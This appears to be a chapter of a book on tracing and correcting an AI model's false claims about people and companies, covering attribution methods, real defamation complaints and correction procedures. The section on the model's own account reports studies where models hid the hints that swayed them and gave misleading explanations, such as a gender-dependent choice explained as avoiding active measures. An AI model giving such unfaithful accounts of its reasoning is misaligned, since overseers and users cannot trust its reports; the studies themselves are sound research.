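A model with one weight shows where the estimate goes wrong. If the weight is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with loss ½(θ − y)², it ends up at their mean, 3. The method predicts that removing the 6 will lower the weight by 1, to 2, but retraining on the other two numbers gives 1.5. The predicted change is a third too small because the 6 was a third of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small for removing one number, but 30% too small for removing 300.

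This matters because the association between Paris Hilton and the company probably comes from thousands of sentences. Removing them all could change the relevant weights substantially, even though they are a tiny part of the training data. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) confirm in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that influence estimates can be inaccurate for groups of examples. Adding a correction term improved their estimates for linear models.

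Koh and Liang tested their method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential training images, the predicted changes closely matched the results of retraining. Their derivation assumes that training has found the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, neither of which is true of a language model. They found the estimates still useful when these assumptions failed, but they tested this on small models. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out H by computing only its product with a vector, but *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this is too slow for trillions of tokens.

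OLMoTrace searches for matching text instead of estimating influence. It takes an answer from one of three OLMo models and finds the longest passages that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation.

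For the largest of these models, Liu and colleagues searched 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. The search is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training text in sorted order, much as a dictionary lists words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the results with an answer about Celine Dion that shares phrases about her birthplace and Eurovision win with the training text.

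Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't establish a cause. For example, "Paris Hilton runs" might match a sentence about a perfume business. The search could also miss the real cause, because the blog could express the false claim in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem in code, where renaming variables broke up the matching passages. On longer snippets, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

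Fact tracing is the task of finding the examples that cause a model to state a fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for this task in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts and identify the facts it gets right only afterwards. They then check whether a tracing method finds the abstracts that state those facts. The Hilton error may be harder to trace, because if overshadowing caused it, there may be no false sentence to find.

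### Looking at internal features

A developer with access to the weights can also look for the association inside the model. The developer runs texts about the celebrity, the company and the city through the model, uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal features, and records which features respond to each text. The developer then lists the texts that activate each feature most. A feature that responds to all three subjects may contribute to the wrong association.

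Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept that people choose, such as celebrity gossip. The developer collects texts with and without the concept and finds the direction v in the model's activations that best separates them. The TCAV score is the share of test questions for which a small step along v makes a given answer more likely (∇f · v > 0). A hypothetical score of 0.9 for "gossip" and the answer "Paris Hilton" would mean that moving the activations slightly towards gossip makes that answer more likely in nine out of ten questions about the hotel chain.

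A suspicious feature can be harmless. The celebrity and the company share a name and a family history, so a model may need a feature for what they have in common. People also have to interpret each feature from examples and can misread it. Switching the feature off is a better test of whether it causes the error. TCAV, like a swap test, can only test concepts that someone has proposed.

### When nobody suspects the fault

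In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that the inspector does not already suspect. They trained image models to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some models, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time. A sound model did so less than 10% of the time for every signal.

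For an image, an attribution method maps the pixels that mattered to the model's prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with an ideal map highlighting only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 across four gradient-based methods, so someone who suspected the tag could use the map to confirm it.

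However, maps from sound models also highlighted the tag, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog images, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, so it highlighted the tag slightly more strongly for the model that did not rely on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Maps of images without the tag could not highlight the tag. Three of the methods did give quite different maps for faulty and sound models on untagged hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a practitioner inspecting one faulty model would have no sound model to compare it with, and a difference between maps does not show what the model relies on.

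Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
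|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an attribution method | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led the typical participant to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that some people noticed a problem. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both the faulty and sound models, so they seem to have made people more wary of either one. Only TCAV combined with a warning lowered the faulty model's median rating to 2.

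These results are hard to reconcile with the two faults Ribeiro and colleagues found with LIME. One was in the newsgroup classifier mentioned earlier, which separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

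Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 12 of whom mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw explanations of the predictions, 25 mentioned snow, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

These faults were much easier to find than a background blur. The misleading words and the snow were visible in the examples, and recognizing them as irrelevant took no special knowledge. The students had all studied machine learning, nearly half had thought of snow before seeing an explanation, and one of the ten predictions labelled a husky on snow as a wolf. They also never saw a classifier without such a fault, so the experiment can't show how often the explanations would have raised a false alarm.

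The image results may not carry over fully to text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested attribution methods on text classifiers with planted word shortcuts. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the methods' success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. The Hilton confusion is among the easier faults to find, because the names are visible in the question and the developer already suspects them. The grammatical cue that Shaib and colleagues found in OLMo-2 is more like the blur, because it isn't tied to any single word.

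Someone who inspects a model without suspecting a particular association must also choose which predictions to examine. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe studies that selected the model's mistakes or a varied set of predictions. Global explanations remove the need to choose but give less detail. In one study they review, these explanations worked better for gender bias in an abusive-language detector than for a less obvious mismatch between types of product reviews.

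### The model's own account

A user can ask the assistant why it named Paris Hilton. It will probably give a plausible reason, but the reason may not be faithful, meaning it may not accurately reflect how the model reached the answer. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests can lead to different conclusions and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

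*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test much like a swap. Researchers add the word "secretly" to a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report and check whether the model's judgement changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a related test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion of which answer to choose, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how researchers judge an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

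Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither place. The Hilton assistant's hidden reasoning might therefore mention the celebrity's family while its answer does not.

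However, a model's failure to mention a hint may be a poor measure of unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint without having relied on it. A written explanation usually leaves out some factors behind an answer, so an omission is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a false statement.

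Mayne and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing whether an explanation helps to predict what the model does next. Five other models tried to predict its answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

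If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

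In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The results support using explanations as clues. However, the questions had only two possible answers and mostly came from tables of data, so the results don't show how well explanations would work for an open question about a hotel chain.

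It is safer to ask a model for an explanation of its own output that the user can test. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten older open models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it, then gave them the edited text to classify. The share of edits that changed the classification, called the flip rate, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

Asking the models to identify the important words first made their edits look more like human reasoning but lowered the flip rate. A more convincing explanation can therefore be less faithful. In the Hilton case, the user could ask the assistant which word to change to stop it naming the celebrity, then change that word and see whether it works.

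### What outsiders can establish

A company that rents a model usually lacks its weights and training data, so it cannot compute gradients or influence, trace the model's answers, or inspect its internal features. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes gradient-based checks as nearly impossible for large proprietary models and notes that researchers instead compare inputs and outputs. LIME and swap tests work this way.

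Explanations can require many queries. "When did the Paris Hilton open?" has six words, so there are 64 combinations of words to keep or delete. If the service does not report probabilities, asking each version 100 times takes 6,400 queries. A swap test with four questions takes 400, or 800 with retrieval both on and off, so it is the better starting point for someone who already suspects that a particular name triggers the wrong association.

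With these tests, the company can find out how often the error occurs, which words trigger it and whether it persists without retrieved pages. Paris Hilton or a regulator could run the same swaps through a public chat window, although they may be unable to turn retrieval off or see which pages the system fetched. None of them can tell whether the model learned a false sentence or common facts overshadowed a rare one. But they can send the exact questions and error rates to the developer, who can reproduce the error and use the model's weights to investigate it.

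## Feedback from users, experts and the people a model describes

Most people who complain about a language model have one wrong answer to report, and few can send the developer a set of test questions and error rates. Some learn of the wrong answer only because someone else believed it. Experts who study an explanation of the model's behaviour can be more precise, but they also make mistakes. An organisation therefore has to work out what each report means, and whether it is true, before changing the model.

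### Complaints from people a model described falsely

The German journalist Martin Bernklau reported on criminal trials for many years. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, the chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the error to his many bylines on court reports, which often put his name beside other people's crimes. A model that registers only this association can't distinguish the person who reported a crime from the person who committed it.

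The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac seems to have had the same trouble with a namesake. In December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with an AI Overview, the summary that Google generates above its search results, and cancelled his concert. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he alleges that the summary said he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. He also alleges that it said he was on the national sex offender registry. Global News' *Alleged defamation* reports that he attributes the claims to articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

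Google said in December that its overviews change often and that it uses misread web pages to improve the system. The false summary stopped appearing, and the First Nation apologised publicly. MacIsaac still sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, alleging that the overview was defectively designed and that Google had not apologised or issued a retraction.

Ashley MacIsaac dropped his defamation lawsuit against Google over an AI summary, CBC reported in August (*Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary*, 2026). He filed the notice on 29 July and gave no reason in it, according to Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). No court tested his claims, so we can't learn from the case who would have been liable.

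The concert's organisers believed the summary and acted on it. People who believe a false answer have no reason to report it, so an operator will receive fewer complaints than there are errors, perhaps far fewer.

Two further complaints come from noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The first concerns its founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed public figure in the case. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on certain prompts, such as those with his name, but only by filtering out everything about him. In April 2024 noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate and fine OpenAI.

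The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer included his real home town and the correct number and sexes of his children. In March 2025, noyb announced a complaint to the Norwegian authority (*AI hallucinations*, 2025). By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people, and it no longer repeated the story.

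Neither of these is clearly a case of entity confusion. A wrong birthday may be somebody else's or made up, and heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes the origin of the Holmen story as completely unclear. Separating Holmen from a real murderer would help if the model had confused the two, but if it invented the crime, an operator who assumed a mix-up would look for the wrong fix.

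### Whether blocking an answer corrects it

Both noyb complaints are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. noyb also cites Article 15, which gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and where it came from, and alleges that OpenAI did not adequately answer Schrems's request. An adequate answer would also have helped diagnose the error, because a wrong date copied from a web page needs a different fix from one the model made up.

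OpenAI reportedly says it can stop the false date from appearing but cannot correct it. noyb replies that a blocked falsehood remains in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. It makes the same objection to the web search that stopped the Holmen story from appearing. The old association may still be in the model, and noyb argues that Holmen could be sure it was gone only if OpenAI retrained the whole model.

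The disagreement is about what there is to rectify. Because the weights hold no separate entry for Schrems, OpenAI could argue that the only inaccurate data are the answers, so consistently correct answers would be enough. noyb could respond that a model which repeatedly gives a false date must hold it in some form, whether or not anyone can find it. noyb's demands are less strict than its argument, since it asks the Norwegian authority to order fine-tuning, not full retraining. Its two announcements give only one side of the dispute, which is for regulators and courts to decide.

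"Blocking" also covers several outcomes that affect the person concerned quite differently. ChatGPT could give Schrems's correct date of birth, decline to give any date, or refuse to discuss him at all. Only the first is rectification in the ordinary sense. The second at least stops the false statement, while the third also removes true information about a public figure. Holmen may prefer not being discussed at all to having an accurate profile, because a chatbot has little reason to discuss a private citizen.

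In the Holmen case, turning off web search would test whether the correction had reached the model's weights. If the story returned, the search results had only been hiding a fault in the weights. If it did not, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, since OpenAI could have changed the model or added a filter in the meantime.

### Two companies in Munich

A complaint by a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary is documented in much more detail. When a user entered the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 and 26 January 2026, AI Overviews for that search began with "yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps, unexpected invoices and frequent name changes.

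The Munich regional court found that the overviews had connected the publishers with dubious companies, although none of the linked pages did so (LG München I, 2026). The court noted that the first source listed was a law firm's warning about somebody else, which did not mention the publishers. The overviews had merged pages, as in the invented Hilton example. The publishers could not ask a website to correct the statement because no website had made it.

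Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publishers say that a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. At some point the overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

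On 28 May the court issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google's system had evaluated the pages in its own words and added a connection that the pages did not contain. Google therefore could not rely on the rules that protect search engines when they only link to other people's pages. Google argued that users could check the links themselves, but the court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse the person who makes it.

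The passage on the duty to check is the most useful one for anyone who handles complaints. The court was open to the idea that this duty might begin only when someone reports a problem, but the publishers had reported theirs twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The court reasoned that Google could compare the overview with the pages behind it without contacting their writers.

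That comparison is easy to make, but it will also flag many true statements. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which 91% of overviews were correct, but the linked pages failed to support 56% of the correct ones. So about 51% of all overviews were correct but unsupported, and 9% were wrong. Even if every wrong overview lacked support, only about 15% of the unsupported ones would be wrong (9 out of 60). That share doesn't carry over to complaints, because people mostly complain about answers they believe to be false. When somebody reports a damaging claim and the linked pages don't support it, the operator has good reason to remove the claim unless the operator can find a source that does support it.

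Google also told the court that machine learning had since changed the text, so there was no danger of repetition. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court disagreed and thought that switching off one answer was not enough, because the system could generate similar content at any time. The court's reasoning is technically sound, since answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Google has announced an appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, it said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". According to the article, Google will probably cite a second German ruling, which LG Berlin II (2026) issued on 1 June. In that case, a perfume company objected to AI texts that mentioned its brands and pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court decided that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, since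 users would see the texts as a form of search and each statement linked to a matching result.

The Decoder presents the Berlin decision as contradicting the Munich one, whereas the law firm SKW Schwarz regards the two as compatible. The firm's reading is more convincing because the courts answered different legal questions, and the Berlin texts largely matched their sources while the Munich texts did not. A model that merges two entities almost always produces a claim that appears in none of its sources, so such errors seem closer to the Munich case. Both rulings come from regional courts, however, and the appeal could change this assessment.

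The Munich court did not apply the GDPR, which protects people, because the claimants were companies. The companies relied instead on German law protecting a company's reputation. In the Hilton case, by the same reasoning, Paris Hilton could demand rectification from an operator subject to the GDPR, but the hotel company would need another legal basis to complain about the same sentence.

### Forms of feedback on an explanation

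All of these people reported an answer. Someone who also sees an explanation can comment on how the model reached the answer, and researchers have collected such comments in several forms. The invented examples below concern an assistant that answers "Who runs the Hilton chain?" with "Paris Hilton".

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "This answer is wrong." | What the right answer is and what caused the error |
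| Word | "Chain" should not have counted | Whether "chain" is a useful clue elsewhere |
| Weight | Lower the score of "Hilton" from 0.5 to 0.2 | Why 0.2 is the right number |
| Rule | "Hilton" before "chain" means the company | What to do with "the Hilton corporation" |
| Internal feature | Ignore the feature that responds to both the celebrity and the company | Whether true answers about her family need it |
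| Free text | "She belongs to the founder's family but doesn't run the company." | How to turn the sentence into a change |

Most of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed were of text classifiers, and most of these asked people which words were relevant. That works well when a word is irrelevant, as "Posting" was in the newsgroup classifier. But in the Hilton question, "Hilton" is both the source of the error and the most important word, so marking it as relevant leaves the error uncorrected, and marking it as irrelevant removes the subject of the question.

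Feedback about combinations of words suits this problem better. The review describes a study by Yao and colleagues (2021) in which people explained how they would reason about a hate-speech detector's mistakes. One explanation stated that when "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, the scores for each word and for the two together should go up. A comparable instruction for the assistant might be that "Hilton" followed by "chain", "corporation" or "hotels" refers to the company. Giving this kind of feedback takes more effort, as the review acknowledges, because people have to think about the rule and its exceptions.

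Other studies matched the feedback to the task. When a program answered questions from tables, people pointed to the part of the table it should have used. When an explanation consisted of training examples, they rated how relevant each example was. An expert shown the pages an assistant retrieved could similarly mark which page is about the celebrity and which is about the company.

Ordinary users mostly give labels, such as a thumbs-down, and developers can train on large numbers of them. On its own, a thumbs-down on the Hilton answer could mean that it was false, too long, rude or slow to arrive. Free text can give much more detail, but in 2021 Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni listed it among the forms of feedback that researchers had yet to explore for this purpose. It is much more practical now that language models can turn a written complaint into a draft list of names and claims. Someone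 should still check the draft with the person who complained, because a model that confuses Paris Hilton with the company could make the same mistake when it reads a complaint about that error.

### How good the feedback is

People generally want to do more than label answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite earlier findings that people dislike being asked constantly for labels, as if they were there only to be consulted. In a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020), some participants who could only confirm or correct a program's labels said their feedback was inadequate.

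In a study by Stumpf and colleagues (2009), people who could comment freely on a program's explanations suggested adding, removing, combining and reweighting words. They drew mainly on common sense and their knowledge of English. A user with this kind of knowledge can suspect that a celebrity does not run an international hotel company without knowing who does, so an operator should treat the user's comment as a reason to look up the answer.

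The same study found that people understood keywords and rules more easily than similar examples from the training data. Some were also puzzled that a missing word could increase the program's confidence. A list of influential training documents may therefore help a developer but confuse a user. A swap test, such as changing "Hilton" to "Hyatt", is probably easier for a user to follow.

Ghai and colleagues (2021), who worked outside language processing, found that people commented on the few features that differed most from what they expected and ignored the rest. If an expert crosses out "chain" and leaves five other words untouched, recording those five as approved would be a mistake. Participants, especially those without technical training, were also poor at correcting weights. Someone can know that "Paris" received too much weight without knowing whether its score should be 0.4 or 0.1.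 It is safer to ask whether a weight is too high or too low and let the developer choose the number by testing.

The review recommends relying on feedback from several people instead of one. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake. Three reviewers who vaguely remember that Paris Hilton is an heiress might all accept that she runs the hotels, so one person with the company's annual report is more useful than many who answer from memory.

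Much of this research predates chat assistants. The early experiments often had fewer than 100 participants and used text classifiers simple enough that people could adjust the word weights directly. The findings about people's habits probably apply to chat assistants better than those about any particular interface.

### What giving feedback does to trust

Two of the studies disagree about whether giving feedback makes people trust a system more. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, people lost trust in a poor model after seeing explanations that revealed its weaknesses, but regained some trust when they could give feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving feedback reduced trust. It also made people think the system was less accurate, whether or not it had improved after the update.

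Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni leave the conflict open, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants had already seen that the model was poor, so being able to correct it could only help. People who start with a good opinion of a system may lose that opinion when they have to pick out its errors. This would explain both results, but as the review describes them, neither study tested it.

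Trust alone is also the wrong target, because how much people trust a system should depend on how good it is. By that standard, Honeycutt and colleagues' result is worrying because people failed to notice real improvements. An operator can address this by reporting the measured change, for example that the assistant named Paris Hilton in 71 of 100 answers before the correction and in 2 afterwards (both figures are invented).

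Smith-Renner and colleagues found that users were most frustrated when they were shown an explanation but had no way to respond to it. Some participants also expected the model to improve after a session whether or not they had given any feedback. A travel company that rents its model may be able to show users an explanation without being able to act on their replies. It should at least tell users where their reports go and which kinds of error it can fix itself.

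Because of these uncertain effects, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider it safer to collect feedback from developers and experts than from end users. When users' feedback is essential, they suggest inferring it from behaviour, or asking for it in a separate survey without revealing that the explanations come from the system in use. Either method might be reasonable for an email sorter, but would be a poor way to treat somebody like MacIsaac, who knows which system described him and wants to hear what its operator has done about it.

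### Turning a report into a specification

A report such as "Your chatbot thinks Paris Hilton runs the hotels" is useful, but it gives developers too little to guide a correction because it doesn't identify the company, give the correct answer or mention the true facts that a careless fix could erase. One workable format for a correction specification has five parts, filled in here for the invented Hilton case.

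| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entities | Paris Hilton, the celebrity; Hilton, the hotel company; Paris, the city; each with its own identifier and description |
| Wrong claim | Paris Hilton runs the hotel company |
| Evidence | The company's latest annual report, with the date someone checked it |
| Scope | Any question about who runs, heads or manages the company, with retrieval on or off |
| Must not change | She is a great-granddaughter of the founder; the company has hotels in Paris; answers about who runs Hyatt |

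The entities come first because the complaint itself may confuse them. "The Paris Hilton information is wrong" could refer to the celebrity or to a hotel. Identifiers make clear which one is meant before anyone debates the facts. They also help when the person complaining gives only a surname, as could easily happen in a case like MacIsaac's.

The wrong claim should be a single statement that someone can judge true or false. The Munich injunction is a good model because it bans eight separate claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Only the publishing house's list includes the claim about invoices after imaginary phone calls, because that claim came from the second overview, which the court treated as affecting only the publishing house. A vaguer order to stop defaming both companies would have been much harder to follow or test.

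The evidence should point to a source instead of just giving a name. Chief executives change, so a specification that contained only the current one's name would eventually produce a new error. Recording the source and the date lets a later reviewer see where the answer came from and look it up again.

Scope is the hardest part of a correction to set. If the correction covers only the question in the complaint, the assistant will still name Paris Hilton when someone asks who "heads" the chain, but if it covers every sentence that contains "Hilton", it will change answers about her family. The Munich court tied its order to the content of the overviews and held that the exact search query was not needed to define the order. Engineers can likewise describe the claim and then list several wordings, including some that the person who complained never tried. "Who owns the company?" needs a separate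 entry, because ownership and management are different facts with different evidence.

The last part protects true answers that are related to the false one. The injunction has no equivalent, because a court that forbids certain statements does not have to decide what a search engine should show instead. Google could presumably comply by showing no overview for the publishers. An operator that wants its assistant to remain useful has to list the related facts it wants to keep. People who know the subject are the best source for this list, and the hotel company's staff would probably think of connections that an engineer would miss.

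The person who reported the error should read the specification before it goes to an engineer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend letting people verify and change their feedback before anyone applies it. This takes a few minutes and would show if a traveller was complaining about a booking rather than the head of the company.

### Checking whether a report is true

An operator needs to establish that the model gave the answer and that the answer is false. A screenshot is weak proof that the model gave it, because anyone can edit an image and the model may answer differently the next time. The operator should look up the exchange in its logs or, if it has no record, repeat the question many times. In Munich, Google disputed that the overviews had appeared as described, but the court accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a whole page of search results. A person who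 finds a false answer should therefore save the question, the date and the complete page.

To establish that an answer is false, the operator should start with the pages the system retrieved. If those pages contradict the answer or concern somebody else, the operator may not need anything more from the person who complained. This approach fails when the answer came from the model's weights, as with Schrems's date of birth, because there may be no pages to compare. The operator then has to find independent evidence or ask the person for it, and should ask for no more personal information than the claim requires.

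OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. A form can collect the exact question and answer, which an angry letter often lacks. But the Munich publishers first complained to an address that could not handle their complaint, and Google took 22 days from their letter to ask for more information. An operator would do better to accept a complaint wherever it arrives and pass it on internally.

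Some requests will be dishonest. The offender whose crimes Google allegedly attributed to MacIsaac could in principle claim mistaken identity himself. A hotel could blame true reports of bedbugs on confusion with another hotel of the same name, and a competitor could submit invented scandals as corrections to a rival's record. Requests should therefore be checked against evidence that the requester does not control, such as a court record, a company register or an established news report. A claim of mistaken identity should also include some evidence that two people exist and that the statement is about the other one.

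This takes time, and a false accusation of murder can do great harm while the operator investigates. Let p be the probability that the reported claim is false, H the harm of leaving a false claim visible during the investigation, and V the harm of hiding a true one. Hiding the claim for the time being is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

If H is 20 times V, this holds whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. The operator should therefore hide an answer that accuses a private citizen of child murder, even if it thinks the complaint is probably unfounded. Hiding a true answer about a minister's corruption conviction before an election could do serious harm, so the balance is different in that case. The ratio of 20 is invented, and nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the inequality explains why severe claims about private people deserve faster action on weaker evidence. Dishonest people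 could exploit that speed, so the operator should set a date when the temporary hiding ends and have a person make the final decision.

### Disputed facts and conflicting interests

In other cases, the evidence is mixed. Google told the Munich court that review sites and forums contained real complaints about the publishers, including unfulfilled subscriptions and unfriendly service. The publishers swore that they had no connection with the dubious companies. A specification should treat the complaints and the alleged connection separately. An operator can check whether two companies are connected, but whether a publisher treats its customers badly is partly a matter of opinion. An answer about that treatment should attribute the complaints to the people who made them and include the publisher's reply.

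When a fact is disputed, the specification can require an answer that describes the dispute, or leave the matter alone until better evidence appears. It can still remove any part that is clearly wrong. Settling the dispute by writing one side's version into the model would be a mistake.

Stakeholders can also agree on the facts and still want different answers. The hotel company's lawyers might prefer that the assistant never mention Paris Hilton when someone asks about the company. She might want it to mention her own businesses before her family. A traveller who asks "When did the Paris Hilton open?" just wants the hotel's opening date. A system trained on ratings might average these preferences, which could produce an answer that suits nobody and would favour whichever group submits the most ratings.

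People with good evidence should settle what is true. The operator is responsible for deciding what the assistant includes in an answer, and should record each decision, who made it and any objections. In the Hilton case, a reasonable policy is to mention the family connection only when a question calls for it. If a question could refer to either the woman or a hotel, the assistant can ask which one the user means.

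## Retraining a model on feedback about its explanations

Suppose an expert sees an explanation of why the assistant answered "Paris Hilton" to "Who runs the Hilton chain?" and replies that the word "chain" should not have counted. Ordinary training uses questions and right answers, so it can't use this remark about the reason for an answer. In explanatory interactive learning methods, a person comments on a model's explanation and the developer revises the model accordingly.

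Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the updates in the 15 studies they reviewed into three kinds. Four studies used two kinds, so the counts below add up to 19.

| Kind of update | Studies | Invented Hilton example |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the model's parameters directly | 4 | Turn down the number that links "chain" to the celebrity |
| Change the training data | 11 | Add sentences in which "chain" goes with the company |
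| Influence the training process | 4 | Penalise the model whenever "chain" pushes it towards the celebrity |

Direct adjustment is fast because it needs no retraining, but it works only when a model has a separate weight for each word. Smith-Renner and colleagues raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that people said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. The results were good, although according to the review, there was no clear reason for choosing 20%. A language model has no single weight for "chain", so the developer has to change the data or the training.

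### Deleting words and adding counterexamples

Ribeiro and colleagues deleted the marked words from the newsgroup posts. This works for a word like "Posting", but not for a word the model needs elsewhere, such as "chain".

Adding counterexamples is more precise. CAIPI, a method by Teso and Kersting (2019), picks an unlabelled example that is likely to improve the model and shows the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. A person marks the words that should not have affected the prediction. CAIPI then creates new training examples that vary those words but keep the label, so that the words stop predicting the label.

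Suppose 10 training sentences contain "chain" and 8 of them are about the celebrity, while 40 of the 100 sentences without the word are about her. A sentence with "chain" then has an 80% chance of being about her, compared with 40% for a sentence without it. If the developer makes five copies of each of the 8 sentences and replaces "chain" with other words in the copies, 80 of the 140 sentences without "chain" are about her, or 57%, so the word is a weaker clue. Adding 10 sentences about the company that contain "chain" instead works better here. Then 8 of the 20 sentences with the word are about the celebrity, which is 40%, the same as without it, so "chain" no longer helps predict whether a sentence is about her.

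Real training text contains far more than 10 such sentences, so the developer may need many counterexamples. In the overshadowing experiments on event locations, reducing the ratio of common to rare examples from 50:1 to 10:1 still left an error rate of 51%.

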